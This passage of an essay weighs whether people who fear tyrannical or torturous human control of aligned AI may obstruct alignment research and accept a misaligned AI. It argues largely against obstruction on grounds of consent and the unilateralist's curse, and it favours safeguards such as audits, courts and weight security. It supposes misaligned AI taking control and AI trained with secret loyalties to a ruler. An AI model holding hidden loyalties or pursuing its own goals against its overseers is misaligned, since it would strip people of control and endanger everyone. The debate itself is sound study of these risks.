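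The commenter who answered him in most detail raised another drawback. If people who worry about extreme suffering become known for trying to let everyone die, powerful people will be less willing to listen to them. This matters most if the obstruction fails and somebody builds aligned AI anyway, because the world would then most need rulers who took extreme suffering seriously.

### May someone impose the risk on everyone else?

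Even if the ranking is right and obstruction works, other people would still bear the added risk of death, and many of them rank the outcomes differently. One reader told Sauer that extreme suffering isn't worse than extinction.

Philosophers have long asked when people may endanger others without their consent. A rule against all such risk would ban driving. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers whether to permit risky acts if those who perform them compensate anyone they harm. Compensation could work for a damaged fence, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), would accept a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most also benefit from the roads.

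Sauer could reply that obstruction benefits everyone, because anyone might become a tyrant's victim. This is hard to defend for people alive today. Suppose obstruction lowers *a* from 0.7 to 0.5, and that aligned AI would create a hell in 1% of cases and send 1% of people there. Obstruction then lowers each person's risk of eternal torment by 1 in 50,000 but raises their risk of living under misaligned AI by 20 percentage points. If misaligned AI means death, obstruction is in a person's interest only if they consider eternal torment at least 10,000 times as bad as dying, as some people would. The calculation also leaves out the trillions of new minds that Sauer worries about, who can't consent.

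Another moral theory is more favorable to him. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he compares individuals' complaints without adding them up. Someone facing eternal torture has a far stronger complaint than someone facing death. Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to discount a complaint when the harm was unlikely beforehand. If they do discount it, the risk of death again counts for much more.

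The obstructor can also point out that AI companies expose everyone to the risk of accidents and tyranny without the public's consent, and that the alignment researchers who help them may add to the danger of tyranny. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it supports letting the public decide whether anyone should build such systems, not letting another small group choose extinction over tyranny on everybody's behalf.

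An official who cancels other people's alignment research needs a much better justification than someone who turns down an alignment job. The official removes protection that the public would otherwise have had, whereas the person who turns down the job withholds only their own labour, which they probably don't owe to anyone.

Officials like this may also be wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that if several people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose any of 20 officials could end a vital research programme, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that this would help. The chance that at least one ends it is 64%.

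### Other ways to prevent the same outcome

Someone who fears one group more than misaligned AI can also try to stop that group from getting or abusing a decisive system. For the person in the second row of the table, who values the feared group's rule at −10, lowering *a* from 0.7 to 0.5 when q is 0.6 raises the expected value from −3.92 to −2.80. Lowering q to about 0.45 instead would raise it by the same amount without making an accident more likely. Laws, audits and refusals would also achieve this if they stopped the group about 24% of the time and the result were as good as control by others.

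These alternatives compare even better for people with less extreme fears. If rule by the feared group is valued at −1, safeguards that worked 5% of the time would match the benefit of obstruction. However terrible the group's rule might be, safeguards would never have to work more than about 29% of the time to match it. Nobody knows whether real safeguards would work that well.

Slowing capability work avoids Sauer's choice between a tyrant and a misaligned AI for as long as the slowdown lasts, because there is no superintelligence yet for a tyrant to control or to be misaligned. One of his readers asked whether he should campaign against building any AI more advanced than today's, but saw no chance of success. Rendall and colleagues are less pessimistic. They write that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety both on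 its own and with other countries. Sauer says that if suffering minds turn out to be useful to every AI, preventing AGI altogether might be the only way to avoid vast suffering. He would have to think the present world is worse than extinction to prefer a misaligned AI that achieves its goals over a successful ban.

Legal limits and outside oversight constrain the people in charge. Courts could bar a president or chief executive from giving an AI secret loyalties, and inspectors with access to the training could look for them. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate, which might help keep sadists out of powerful jobs. This would lower *h*, the chance that human control turns into hell, without making AI less safe. But *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* warns that drawing attention to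 sadism could spread the ideas behind it.

Some measures reduce both dangers. Better security around a model's weights makes them harder for a rogue AI to copy and for a would-be dictator to steal. One of Davidson's readers saw his argument as a strong reason for such security, because people able to steal from a leading AI company would be especially worrying rulers. Training can also address both dangers. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage of Anthropic's constitution that lists takeover by AI and takeover by people, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst catastrophes.

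A person could support all of these measures and still obstruct alignment research. Even if q fell from 0.6 to 0.45, someone who valued the feared group's rule at −10 would still prefer misaligned AI to the lottery, since q would have to fall below 0.09 to change their mind. But their time and influence are limited, and obstruction can weaken the audits and refusals they also rely on. By their own values, obstruction is the worse choice if the same effort spent elsewhere would lower the chance of the feared outcome more, or lower it as much with less risk of an accident.

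The case for obstruction is strongest when the obstructor has no alternative. Suppose a dictatorship has nearly finished a decisive AI system. The dictator is certain to control it, no court or foreign government can stop him, and he will switch it on whether or not it is aligned. Only one engineer knows how to make it obey, and she has good evidence that a misaligned version would be less terrible than the dictator's rule. If she can't destroy the system, delay it or make it refuse his orders, withholding the method is rational by her own values.

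Even then, she would be accepting a risk for people who never agreed to it. She could reply that helping the dictator would also put them at terrible risk, and that she could not ask them which risk they preferred. A researcher in an open society has much less excuse, because elections, courts and competing developers still exist and somebody else probably knows the method.
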